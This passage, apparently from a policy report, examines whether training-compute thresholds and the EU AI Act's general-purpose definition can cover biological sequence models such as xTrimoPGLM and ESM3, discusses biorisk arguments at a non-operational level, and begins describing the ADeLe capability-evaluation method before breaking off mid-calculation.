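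Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) shows how large the resulting gap could be. The public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, averaging perhaps 200 amino acids each, or 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per amino acid. A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically sees about 10 trillion tokens, so even if its developer included every protein in those databases, only 14 per cent of the data would be biological. If the compute is spread evenly over the tokens, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would go into proteins, fourteen times the biological threshold, and the developer would not have to report it. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was already a milder case. It used more than 10²³ operations and learned partly from protein and DNA databases, but most of its data was text.

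President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to implement the reporting duties, but the revocation left it unclear whether the rule would be finalized.

### How Epoch AI collects its figures

The order prompted Epoch AI's 2024 survey. Epoch AI collected nearly a hundred models from published reviews, benchmark leaderboards, popular Hugging Face downloads and past entrants to CASP, the protein-structure contest. It plotted training compute for 46 of them.

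One model was over the biological threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in 2023. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it.

An estimate based on the hardware is higher. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision normally used for such training. At 30 to 50 per cent of that speed, the run would have used between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two or three times the first estimate. The difference may arise because the chips stood idle for part of the period or ran less efficiently than usual. Both estimates are above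 10²³ and well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the order would have applied to the model in the same way.

Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* says the group prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used. For DNABERT, a small model of DNA, it used both methods. The hardware method, based on 25 days of training on eight chips, gave an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and counting operations gave 8.1 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean (the square root of their product), about 1.1 × 10²⁰. It also grades its confidence in each entry. For the top grade, it is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For the next two grades, the factors are 10 and 31.

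Independent estimates of the same model's training compute also differ. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts ProtBERT, an older protein language model, at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Epoch AI's 2024 survey lists it among models that used 10²² FLOP or more.

In June 2025, only 147 of the 368 biological models in the dataset had an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to have missed a model far above the trend, because large training runs tend to perform well and attract attention. This is reasonable for published work, but pharmaceutical companies also train models in-house, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about those.

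### Growth since 2021

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years, about as fast as for language models. At that rate, protein models seemed likely to soon reach the compute thresholds meant for chatbots.

A larger dataset of 361 models gave different results. Epoch AI separated protein language models from specialised predictors such as AlphaFold, and found that the top language models used about ten times as much compute. Among the four largest models of each kind at any given time, compute growth slowed to 3.7 times a year for language models from around May 2021, and to 2.2 times a year for specialised predictors from around May 2022. Villalobos and Atanasov, announcing the expanded data in 2025, also describe rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown.

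The slowdown is more credible than the exact rates, which are based on only 18 language models and 17 predictors. The uncertainty range for growth in the predictors' training compute is 1.1 to 7.4 times a year. If Epoch AI tracks the ten largest predictors instead of four, the estimate becomes 4.3 times a year, with a range of 0.3 to 22, which includes both steep decline and very rapid growth. The evidence that the growth rate changed at all, instead of staying constant, is also statistically weak.

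In February 2026, Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, nearly all of them for biology. It used language models to find them among about 34,000 search results, and researchers reviewed 72 of the most notable by hand. Compute estimates exist for only a small subset and range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest biology-specific training runs still used about a hundred times less compute than frontier runs.

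At the end of 2025, the largest known training runs for biological models used around 10²⁴ FLOP. If compute had kept growing eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM, the largest would have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the amount and quality of data, which it says limit biological models more than compute does. Developers also reuse one another's work. About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, most often ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta.

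### Scientific and frontier models compared

The table compares these figures with those for other kinds of model. The thresholds are 10²³ FLOP, used in the order and the European Commission's guidelines; 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk; and 10²⁶ FLOP, used in the order and California's law.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
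| Structure predictor (such as AlphaFold 3) | Not found; probably around 10²³ or less | Inferred from the tenfold gap | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| DNABERT (DNA) | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | Estimate | No | No | No |
| ESM2-150M (protein, small) | 0.9–1.0 × 10²¹ | Estimate | No | No | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (protein, large) | 6 × 10²³ | Estimate | Yes | No | No |
| Largest biology-specific runs, early 2026 | About 10²⁴ | Estimate | Yes | No | No |
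| Weather model (such as GraphCast) | Not found | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Driving model | Not found | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (frontier model of 2024) | 3.8–4.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from published details | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current frontier model | Not found; about 10²⁶ in early 2026 | Inferred from the hundredfold gap | Yes | Yes | Borderline |

The estimate for ESM2-150M comes from *ProtModernBERT*. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, comes from *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the EU's Joint Research Centre. It has the same title as the 2024 paper in which Heim and Koessler called compute an initial filter. The inferred figure for a current frontier model is the least reliable in the table because it is the product of two rounded numbers and is already most of a year old.

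Parameter counts alone can't be used to estimate the missing compute figures for weather and driving models. Erben and colleagues explain that a convolutional network, a common design for handling images, applies the same parameters repeatedly across an image, so its compute depends on image size as well as parameter count. A driving system that uses such a network on its camera images can need a lot of compute even with few parameters. The weather model GraphCast similarly reuses its parameters across the globe. The number of chips and the length of training are a better starting point for estimating these models' compute.

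### The case for thresholds

One advantage of a compute threshold is that it lets officials decide early which developers owe which duties. Large runs cost too much to start without a plan, and Erben and colleagues think a developer will typically know whether a model will exceed a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Nobody can test the model's capabilities that early because it hasn't been trained yet.

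An outsider can also check the figure. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. The two ways of estimating compute can be checked against each other. Across 23 models with both estimates, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple rule of thumb came within about 6 per cent of a detailed count. A company and a regulator have much less room to disagree about how many operations went into training a model than about whether it can reason.

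LawAI adds that compute is hard to cut without making the model worse, which limits evasion. It also notes that compute rises with spending, so a high threshold automatically spares universities and small companies. Estimates of the dollar cost are uncertain. Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million, while Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the high millions. This uncertainty is a reason to set the threshold in FLOP rather than dollars.

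The evidence that compute tracks capability comes mainly from language models. As their training compute rises, their error in predicting the next token falls in a fairly regular way. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models that shows this pattern. They want to use compute to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, and would raise the AI Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to do so. LawAI likewise treats compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny of large general-purpose models. These are good arguments for ranking chatbots by compute, but they don't show that compute can be used to distinguish a chatbot from a protein model.

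One of Erben and colleagues' examples suggests that governance can't separate narrow AI from general-purpose AI by measuring training compute. All the training compute for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system from 2017, went into learning one board game, Go. The system learned by playing against itself. Searching ahead to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while adjusting the model's parameters afterwards took only about 10¹¹. Erben and colleagues would count both, since the search produced the examples from which the model learned. An estimate based only on parameters and training examples would miss more than 99 per cent of the total.

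### The case against

Researchers still disagree about thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while statistics on how people use a released model track risk well but may be hard to collect.

LawAI cites estimates, all from before 2025, that better algorithms for language models and image classifiers halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 would need about a sixteenth of the compute that the same performance required in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order. To cover the same level of performance, the biological threshold would have had to fall from 10²³ to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is the figure *ProtModernBERT* gives for ProtBERT, a model that is years old. Protein models may not improve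 at the same rate, though *ProtModernBERT* reports large reductions in compute from better-chosen data and better training methods.

Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold can rise with the frontier, so that it always catches the few largest models. That works for monitoring the frontier, but the biological threshold was meant to catch models that might help someone make a weapon. A protein model that is dangerous at 10²³ FLOP is still dangerous after someone else trains a larger one, and a threshold that rises with the frontier could miss it.

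Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability in another way. Like the European Commission, Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model, though they would count the operations it performs while guiding the smaller one. They would also leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, although Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their reasons are practical, since a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, and one widely used dataset drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. In biology, for example, AlphaFold's public database holds 214 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories have determined by experiment. A new model can benefit from AlphaFold's training by learning from those predictions, without any of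 AlphaFold's compute appearing in its total.

Developers can also shift compute from training to the time of use. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a larger one that answers at once. Erben and colleagues concede that this has weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability, but they consider compute used by downstream users outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers. A little additional training can have a similar effect. In one study they cite, about 2 per cent more compute raised a small model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. *Beyond Training* lists four known ways to reach frontier capability from below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at the time of use.

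The most serious objection to compute thresholds for scientific models is that a small model can be dangerous. LawAI gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. No plausible compute threshold would have covered it. Researchers changed the tool to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it had proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. These were computer predictions, and making such a compound is a separate problem.

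Thresholds low enough to catch such tools would also cover much else. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several harmful campaigns using small AI models with the compute needed for ordinary business and academic projects. It concludes that thresholds strict enough to block the campaigns would significantly disrupt the ordinary projects. LawAI accepts that the compute needed in some fields may be too low for a threshold to be practical.

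Erben and colleagues would rely on the European Commission to move small dangerous models into the upper tier by decision. But the Commission can do this only for general-purpose models. If MegaSyn is too narrow to count as one, neither the threshold nor a Commission decision can apply to it.

### What compute can tell apart

At the highest levels, training compute currently separates biology models from frontier AI quite well. No known biology-specific model has come near 10²⁵ FLOP, and frontier models are above it. A rule that applied only above 10²⁵ FLOP would exclude the known biology models without having to define generality. But the gap reflects budgets and data, and it could narrow if biologists found a way to use more compute. Other fields may not have the same gap. Driving companies can record video from whole fleets of cars, so a shortage of data is less likely to keep their models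 small.

Between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, training compute is almost no guide to what kind of model was trained, because the number of operations is the same whether the tokens are amino acids or English words. Epoch AI places xTrimoPGLM, which can work only with proteins, at roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can write an essay or a short program. The European Commission's small reference models used up to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for xTrimoPGLM.

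Any rule with a compute threshold low enough to cover this range therefore needs another criterion to identify the scientific models. The executive order's criterion was the training data, the Commission's is the kind of output, and California's is whether the developer designed the model for generality. Each requires the kind of judgement that a compute threshold was meant to avoid.

Proposed treaty caps on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with no exemption for science, xTrimoPGLM would be legal if inspectors counted its training operations, but not if they estimated its compute from the chips used. The geometric mean of the two estimates, between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is close to the cap.

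## Case study: the protein model ESM3 under European law

The European definition leaves open whether breadth within a domain counts as generality. ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a good test case. It performs several different tasks, all involving proteins, and its largest version was trained with more compute than the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

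### One model, several tasks

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, which represents each protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function as tokens. A separate network compresses the arrangement of atoms around each amino acid into one of 4,096 possible structure tokens. The function tokens stand for keywords from biological databases. During training, the developers hid a random share of the tokens, from a few to nearly all, and ESM3 learned to predict them.

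Since the gaps could fall anywhere, users can choose what to supply and what to ask for. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, or propose sequences that would fold into a given structure, a task called inverse folding. It can also label a protein's likely function or complete a new protein from a few fragments, all without retraining.

To test the last of these, the developers gave the middle-sized version a handful of the amino acids that make jellyfish and corals glow, together with part of the structure around them. They made 88 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. Several of the designs that were more like natural glowing proteins were about as bright as those proteins. One that resembled them much less also glowed, but about fifty times more faintly. Starting again from that design, the developers found another that was about as bright as natural glowing proteins,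 although it differed from its nearest known relative at 96 positions.

ESM3 comes in versions with about 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open, and run it themselves. The company offers the two larger versions only through its online interface, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), which applies the AI Act to the model.

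Hayes and colleagues tested the three versions of ESM3 on 46 problems that required a new protein to hold a given binding site in the right position. The small model solved 9.5 per cent, the medium 19.0 and the large 26.8. After fine-tuning on examples of better and worse answers, the large model solved 65.5 per cent and the small one 18.8. The definition in Article 3(63) of the Act depends partly on what a model can do "competently", so one version of ESM3 might meet it while another does not.

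### The compute figure belongs to the largest version

Qureshi and colleagues give the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and conclude that even this version is ten times over the Commission's threshold of 10²³. That is almost certainly a slip. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need this many training tokens to use so much compute:

1.07 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 1.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.27 × 10¹⁴

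That is 127 trillion tokens. The full ESM3 dataset had 771 billion unique tokens, so the developers would have had to go through it about 165 times.

Hayes and colleagues give the same figure for the 98-billion-parameter version, where it agrees with the rule of thumb. That model processed about 4.2 million tokens in each of 430,000 training steps, or 1.8 trillion in total, which gives 6 × (98.5 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper lists two training runs for the small version.

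| | Small (1.4 billion) | Medium (7.7 billion) | Large (98.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 80 or 320 billion | 550 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.7 × 10²⁰ or 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²² | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| At least a billion parameters (Recital 98)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10²³ FLOP? | No | No | Yes |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | No | No | No |

Even if ESM3-open used as much compute as the larger of the two small runs, that would be only 1/37 of the Commission's threshold. The medium version used about a quarter of the threshold.

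The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues built their case on ESM3-open, the version that a malicious user could most easily copy and run. If their compute figure were right, only the Commission's condition about language would keep ESM3-open from meeting the criterion for general-purpose models. With the correct figure, ESM3-open also fails the compute condition, so no reinterpretation of "language" would make it meet the criterion. The medium version would have met the lower compute threshold of 10²² FLOP in the Commission's consultation paper, but ESM3-open would not.

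### A billion parameters, but how much data?

Recital 98 provides the strongest textual support for applying the Act to ESM3. Every version has at least the billion parameters that the recital mentions, and hiding tokens during training is a standard form of self-supervision. Qureshi and colleagues therefore think the recital could bring even the small version under the Act.

The recital also requires a large amount of data, which makes this less certain. The Commission equated Recital 98 with 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 17 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. The small ESM3 runs used at most 320 billion tokens. However, the recital does not specify what the amount of data should be compared with. The largest ESM3 model was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, which is a very large dataset for biology but a modest one compared with the text used to train a chatbot.

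Recital 99 points the other way, since ESM3 makes none of the kinds of content that it gives as examples.

### Are protein sequences a language?

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) proposes a simple way to bring the largest version of ESM3 under the rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission's criterion is whether a model can "generate language", and it does not specify human language. ESM3-large generates sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot generates sequences of words, and it meets the compute threshold. The guidelines mention "natural language" only in examples, which Hopkins does not take to be exhaustive. On this reading, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, need only confirm that biological languages qualify.

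A footnote in the guidelines gives this some support, though Hopkins does not mention it. The European Commission counts computer code as text, so the criterion already covers more than the languages people speak. Protein sequences are also written as strings of letters.

But a list of chess moves is also text, and the Commission's chess example assumes a model that cannot generate text. The Commission's reason for singling out language, that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, is an even stronger argument against covering ESM3. Hopkins answers that ESM3-large does all three in the language of proteins. It arguably does, but English can describe subjects as different as leases, fevers and theorems, whereas an amino acid sequence can only specify a protein. The Commission chose language as a sign of a model's breadth, and protein sequences are a poor sign of that.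 Qureshi and colleagues, who would like ESM3 to be covered, also conclude that the guidelines mean human language.

They exaggerate slightly when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. Users can steer it with keywords describing a protein's function, from a vocabulary of 68,103 in the full model, and it can also predict such keywords. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) overstates the model's use of language when it describes ESM3 as responding to natural-language prompts, because the keywords are only labels and can't be used to hold a conversation.

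A lawyer might still argue that ESM3's labels count as language. The Commission sets a low bar here, accepting that a sound-effects model "can generate language" even if its speech becomes incoherent within a short conversation. But it still places that model outside the general-purpose category, because the model can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. Even if the argument about language succeeded, the dispute would then be about whether ESM3 can do a wide enough range of tasks.

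### Whether breadth within biology is enough

Hopkins's other route relies on an exception in the guidelines, under which a model that doesn't meet the criterion can still "exceptionally" meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. This is the only route open to ESM3-open. Qureshi and colleagues list five tasks that might count towards generality: generating new sequences, predicting structure, inverse folding, labelling function and designing proteins step by step. They find the Act ambiguous on whether generality within one field is enough, but think the guidelines resolve the ambiguity by excluding biological models.

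One of Qureshi and colleagues' arguments for that conclusion doesn't work. The Commission excludes a music generator that can sing lyrics, and they infer that if narrow human-language ability is not enough, a model with none "plainly cannot" qualify. But the music generator is excluded because it only makes music, not because its command of language is limited, and the exception exists for models that miss the language condition. The Commission's example of a model of "physical systems", which Qureshi and colleagues think closely matches ESM3, is also excluded only if it can do no more than a narrow set of tasks.

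Hopkins makes a better argument from how the Commission treats image generators. The Commission concedes that they usually have a narrower range than language models, but accepts that they may be general-purpose because flexible image generation can serve many distinct tasks. A model can therefore qualify as general-purpose even if it produces only one kind of output, and anyone who accepts this for images needs to explain why proteins are different.

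I think the obvious difference between an image generator and ESM3 is that pictures can be of anything. An advertiser, an architect and a schoolteacher can all use the same image generator for otherwise unrelated work, while everyone who uses ESM3 wants to learn about proteins or design them. Whether this difference is decisive depends on what "distinct" means, which the Act never defines.

Hopkins also suggests counting what biological models can do in combination, such as when one model's output is fed into another that predicts a further property. This would classify far too many models as general-purpose. Article 3(63) already separately requires that a model can be integrated into other systems, and a weather model meets that requirement as easily as ESM3 does.

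ESM3-open also may not perform all five tasks competently. It predicts structures nearly as well as ESMFold, a dedicated structure predictor, scoring 0.83 against 0.86 on one standard set of proteins, where 1 is perfect. But the small model did much worse on the binding-site problems. If the Commission counted only the tasks that ESM3-open does well, it might count fewer than five.

On balance, the text favours leaving ESM3 out of the general-purpose category. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission expects to use the exception rarely, and the case for exclusion is stronger if "significant generality" requires more than performing many tasks. But a court could reasonably decide otherwise for the large version.

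### Designation cannot replace general-purpose status

The largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk tier by decision under Article 51(1)(b), on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII and find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to the "high-impact capabilities" that otherwise put a model in that tier.

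Annex XIII seems well suited to this case. Its criteria include model size, data quality, and the type of inputs and outputs, for which it gives biological sequences as an example. Qureshi and colleagues add that ESM3 is a state-of-the-art model for protein design.

But Article 51 sets out when "a general-purpose AI model" shall be classified as one with systemic risk. The Commission must therefore decide first whether the model is general-purpose under Article 3(63), and only then whether it meets one of the conditions in Article 51. If the model is not general-purpose, Annex XIII does not apply, however dangerous the model is. Article 3(65) contains the same restriction, because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues agree on this point, and I see nothing in the wording that allows another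 reading.

The annex's mention of biological sequences shows that legislators were thinking about biology, but not that they thought a protein model was general-purpose. One could argue that they would hardly have mentioned these sequences if no model of them could be general-purpose. But the mention also covers a large language model that can read and write DNA. Such a model would be general-purpose on anyone's view, and its biological abilities would then be a reason to designate it.

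ESM3 falls outside the rules for general-purpose AI because it lacks breadth, so the law separates narrow from general AI as designed. Critics object that breadth is the wrong test, because Recital 110 lists biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development among the dangers the upper tier is meant to address.

### How much risk the gap leaves

Qureshi and colleagues support that objection with a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from forming the intention to cause harm to releasing an agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They base these judgements on the model's documentation and acknowledge that no experiment has validated them.

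Making several steps slightly easier can matter because their chances of success multiply. If each of the seven steps had a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising four of those chances to 60 per cent would roughly double that to 1.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real steps are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. If one of the other three steps had a chance of one in a thousand, the same help would still roughly double the total, but only from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000.

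Peppin and colleagues think the hard steps are of that kind. They reviewed the evidence up to late 2024 and found no known case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. Creating a new pathogen takes deep expertise, money and extensive testing, which software does not supply, so they expect the risk to come mainly from states and other sophisticated users. They also point to scarce data and to the poor performance of predicted structures in some drug-design work. They conclude that biological harm from AI is a future risk rather than an immediate one, but that it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

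The review by Peppin and colleagues is now two years old, the field changes quickly, and an absence of known cases is weak evidence about rare events. The review is therefore better support for doubting that ESM3 was dangerous in 2024 than for leaving its successors unregulated. It doesn't support the Commission's approach either, because it recommends focusing on models built or adapted for biology instead of all general-purpose models, which is nearly the opposite of what the guidelines do.

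ESM3-open is also a weaker example of a dangerous model than its availability suggests. Before training it, the developers removed 10.6 million sequences that were either unique to viruses or from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 14 per cent of the function keywords. The model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for these proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for others. The developers took these precautions voluntarily. If ESM3 falls outside the category of general-purpose models, the Act's rules for that category do not oblige the developer of a similar model to do the same.

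### What wider coverage would cost research

Hopkins anticipates the objection that regulation would stifle useful biology, and answers that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exemption would protect academic work. How well this answers the objection depends on which of the two routes the AI Office takes.

If protein sequences counted as language, the threshold of 10²³ FLOP would still apply. Few known biological models exceed it, so most university laboratories would be unaffected. The provider of a general-purpose model in the lower tier mainly has to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A company able to train ESM3-large can presumably do this.

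If breadth within biology counted as generality, any group whose protein model did several things well would have to ask whether the model was covered, however small it was. Hopkins wants general guidance instead of case-by-case rulings, partly to avoid uneven treatment. But guidance on biological generality would need to specify how many tasks are enough, and the Commission has already declined to draw up a list of tasks for models in general.

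The Act's research exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Hopkins considers ESM3-large outside it because the model has commercial uses. But ESM3-open's developers trained it for release to academic researchers, so they could argue that the Act does not apply to it at all, even if it is general-purpose. The exemption, which reduces the burden on research, might therefore also cover the version that Qureshi and colleagues worry about most.

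### Four remedies

The quickest remedy that Qureshi and colleagues propose is for the Commission to read "generality" and "distinct tasks" broadly, declare ESM3 general-purpose and then designate it under Article 51(1)(b). This requires no new law and no minimum compute, so it could in principle cover ESM3-open. It would also be the easiest decision to challenge, because the Commission would be departing from what its own guidelines appear to mean. The Commission would also have to show that the model has high-impact capabilities, and a subjective mapping is weak evidence of that.

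The Commission could instead revise the guidelines by dropping the language condition, adding an exception to it or introducing a test of generality within a domain. It can do this alone. Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine a revision with designation. On the corrected compute figures, dropping the language condition alone would cover ESM3-large, which users can reach only through an interface with safety filters, but not ESM3-open, which anyone can copy. It would also cover a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, at least as a starting assumption. A domain test could cover ESM3-open, but only if the Commission also dropped the compute threshold.

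Amending Article 51 would be more robust. Legislators could let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, general-purpose or not. They would also have to change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which would otherwise still limit designation to general-purpose models. This is the cleanest of the four options because it would no longer use generality as a test for hazard, but it is also slow. Legislators were amending the Act in the summer of 2026, and the changes that Mayer Brown lists from that round do not include this one.

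Finally, the EU could use other laws. Its export controls on dual-use goods cover some biotechnology but do not list biological AI models. Adding these models would help limit their spread across borders but would do little to prevent misuse within the EU. Qureshi and colleagues also mention that the proposed European Biotech Act could include risk assessments of biological tools. Such a law could define the models it covers by their purpose, so regulators would not need to decide whether a protein model is general.

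### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now test some of these interpretations. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On the same day, the Commission's Joint Research Centre publicised its study *Biological AI models* (2026). The study draws on a dataset of 480 such models, examines their capabilities and readiness for practical use, and sets out policy considerations for the EU.

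Designating ESM3 as a systemic-risk model would not guarantee good oversight. Providers of such models already have to assess biological risks, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes how much discretion the present rules leave them. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so regulators struggle to compare the results. ESM3's provider would have less precedent to follow, because most of the practice so far comes from language models.

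### Other models in the same position

Qureshi and colleagues expect the gap to extend to AlphaFold, RFdiffusion (which designs protein structures) and ProtGPT2 (which generates protein sequences). They are right as far as the language condition goes, since none of these models communicates in human language. Hopkins would add Evo 2, the DNA model.

The argument about breadth applies less well to other models. ESM3 is an unusually strong candidate for a general protein model because its developers built it to work from any mix of sequence, structure and function. ProtGPT2 does much less, so it might not count as general-purpose even if ESM3-large did. If ESM3-large were found too narrow, most other protein models would fall outside the definition too. There is no comparable doubt about GraphCast, which does one job. A model that handled both proteins and ordinary English would meet the language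 condition even without Hopkins's reading.

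## Capability tests: measuring generality and measuring hazard

The legal case over ESM3 depends on whether a protein model can do a wide enough range of tasks, not on how dangerous it is. A regulator could test a model for this generality or for *hazard*, which is how much the model could help someone cause serious harm, regardless of its range.

### Four domains instead of a list of tasks

The European Commission considered it infeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model should be able to do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) suggests measuring a few broad mental abilities instead. Burden and colleagues wrote it as outside experts, so it does not represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre published it in October 2025, three months after the Commission's guidelines, although the experts' work had already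 informed those guidelines. One of the experts, José Hernández-Orallo, now sits on the AI Office's scientific panel.

Burden and colleagues start from 14 abilities that earlier researchers adapted from theories of human intelligence. They choose four as a minimum for a general-purpose model: attention and search (finding what matters in a stream of information); comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction (generalising from examples or instructions); and quantitative and logical reasoning. They accept that other selections may be defensible. The ten they leave out include sensorimotor interaction, the ability a driving system needs most, so such a system would get no credit for what it does best. That is reasonable in a test for models like the one behind a chatbot.

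### How ADeLe derives an ability level

An ordinary benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. The same model can score above 90 per cent on one reasoning test and below 15 per cent on a more demanding one, according to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the method that Burden and colleagues recommend. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, called ADeLe for "annotated demand levels".

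Every question is rated on 18 scales before any model answers it. Each scale runs from 0 (the question doesn't need the ability) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, five cover knowledge, and the other two record how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

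Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the evaluator keeps only the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. Without this step, a model might fail a reasoning question because it lacked medical knowledge. The evaluator then calculates the share of correct answers at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

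About 3,800 questions remained for testing Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62 per cent of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would bring the average below 40 per cent but leave the ability score at 4.3. This stability is useful in a legal test because a developer could not change the result just by arguing for an easier or harder mix of questions. The ratings also help predict whether a model will succeed on new tasks. Microsoft reports about 88 per cent accuracy for such predictions with models like GPT-4o.

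Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten could answer a level-1 question, one in a hundred a level-2 question, and so on. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The result would depend on whom the evaluators recruited, since a question most of the public can't answer may be routine for an engineer.

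### From ability levels to a verdict

Take an invented language model that a company built to answer customers' questions. The evaluator first decides what to test, for example whether the model may use a calculator or search the web. In this case it may not. The evaluator then checks that the model can take instructions, and runs the questions. On those that mainly require quantitative and logical reasoning, the results are:

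| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | 81% | 56% | 28% | 10% |

The curve passes 50 per cent at about 3.2. Suppose the model reaches 4.2 for attention and search, 4.6 for comprehension and expression, and 4.1 for conceptualisation. Burden and colleagues discuss three ways of averaging the four levels:

Arithmetic mean: (4.2 + 4.6 + 4.1 + 3.2) ÷ 4 = 4.03

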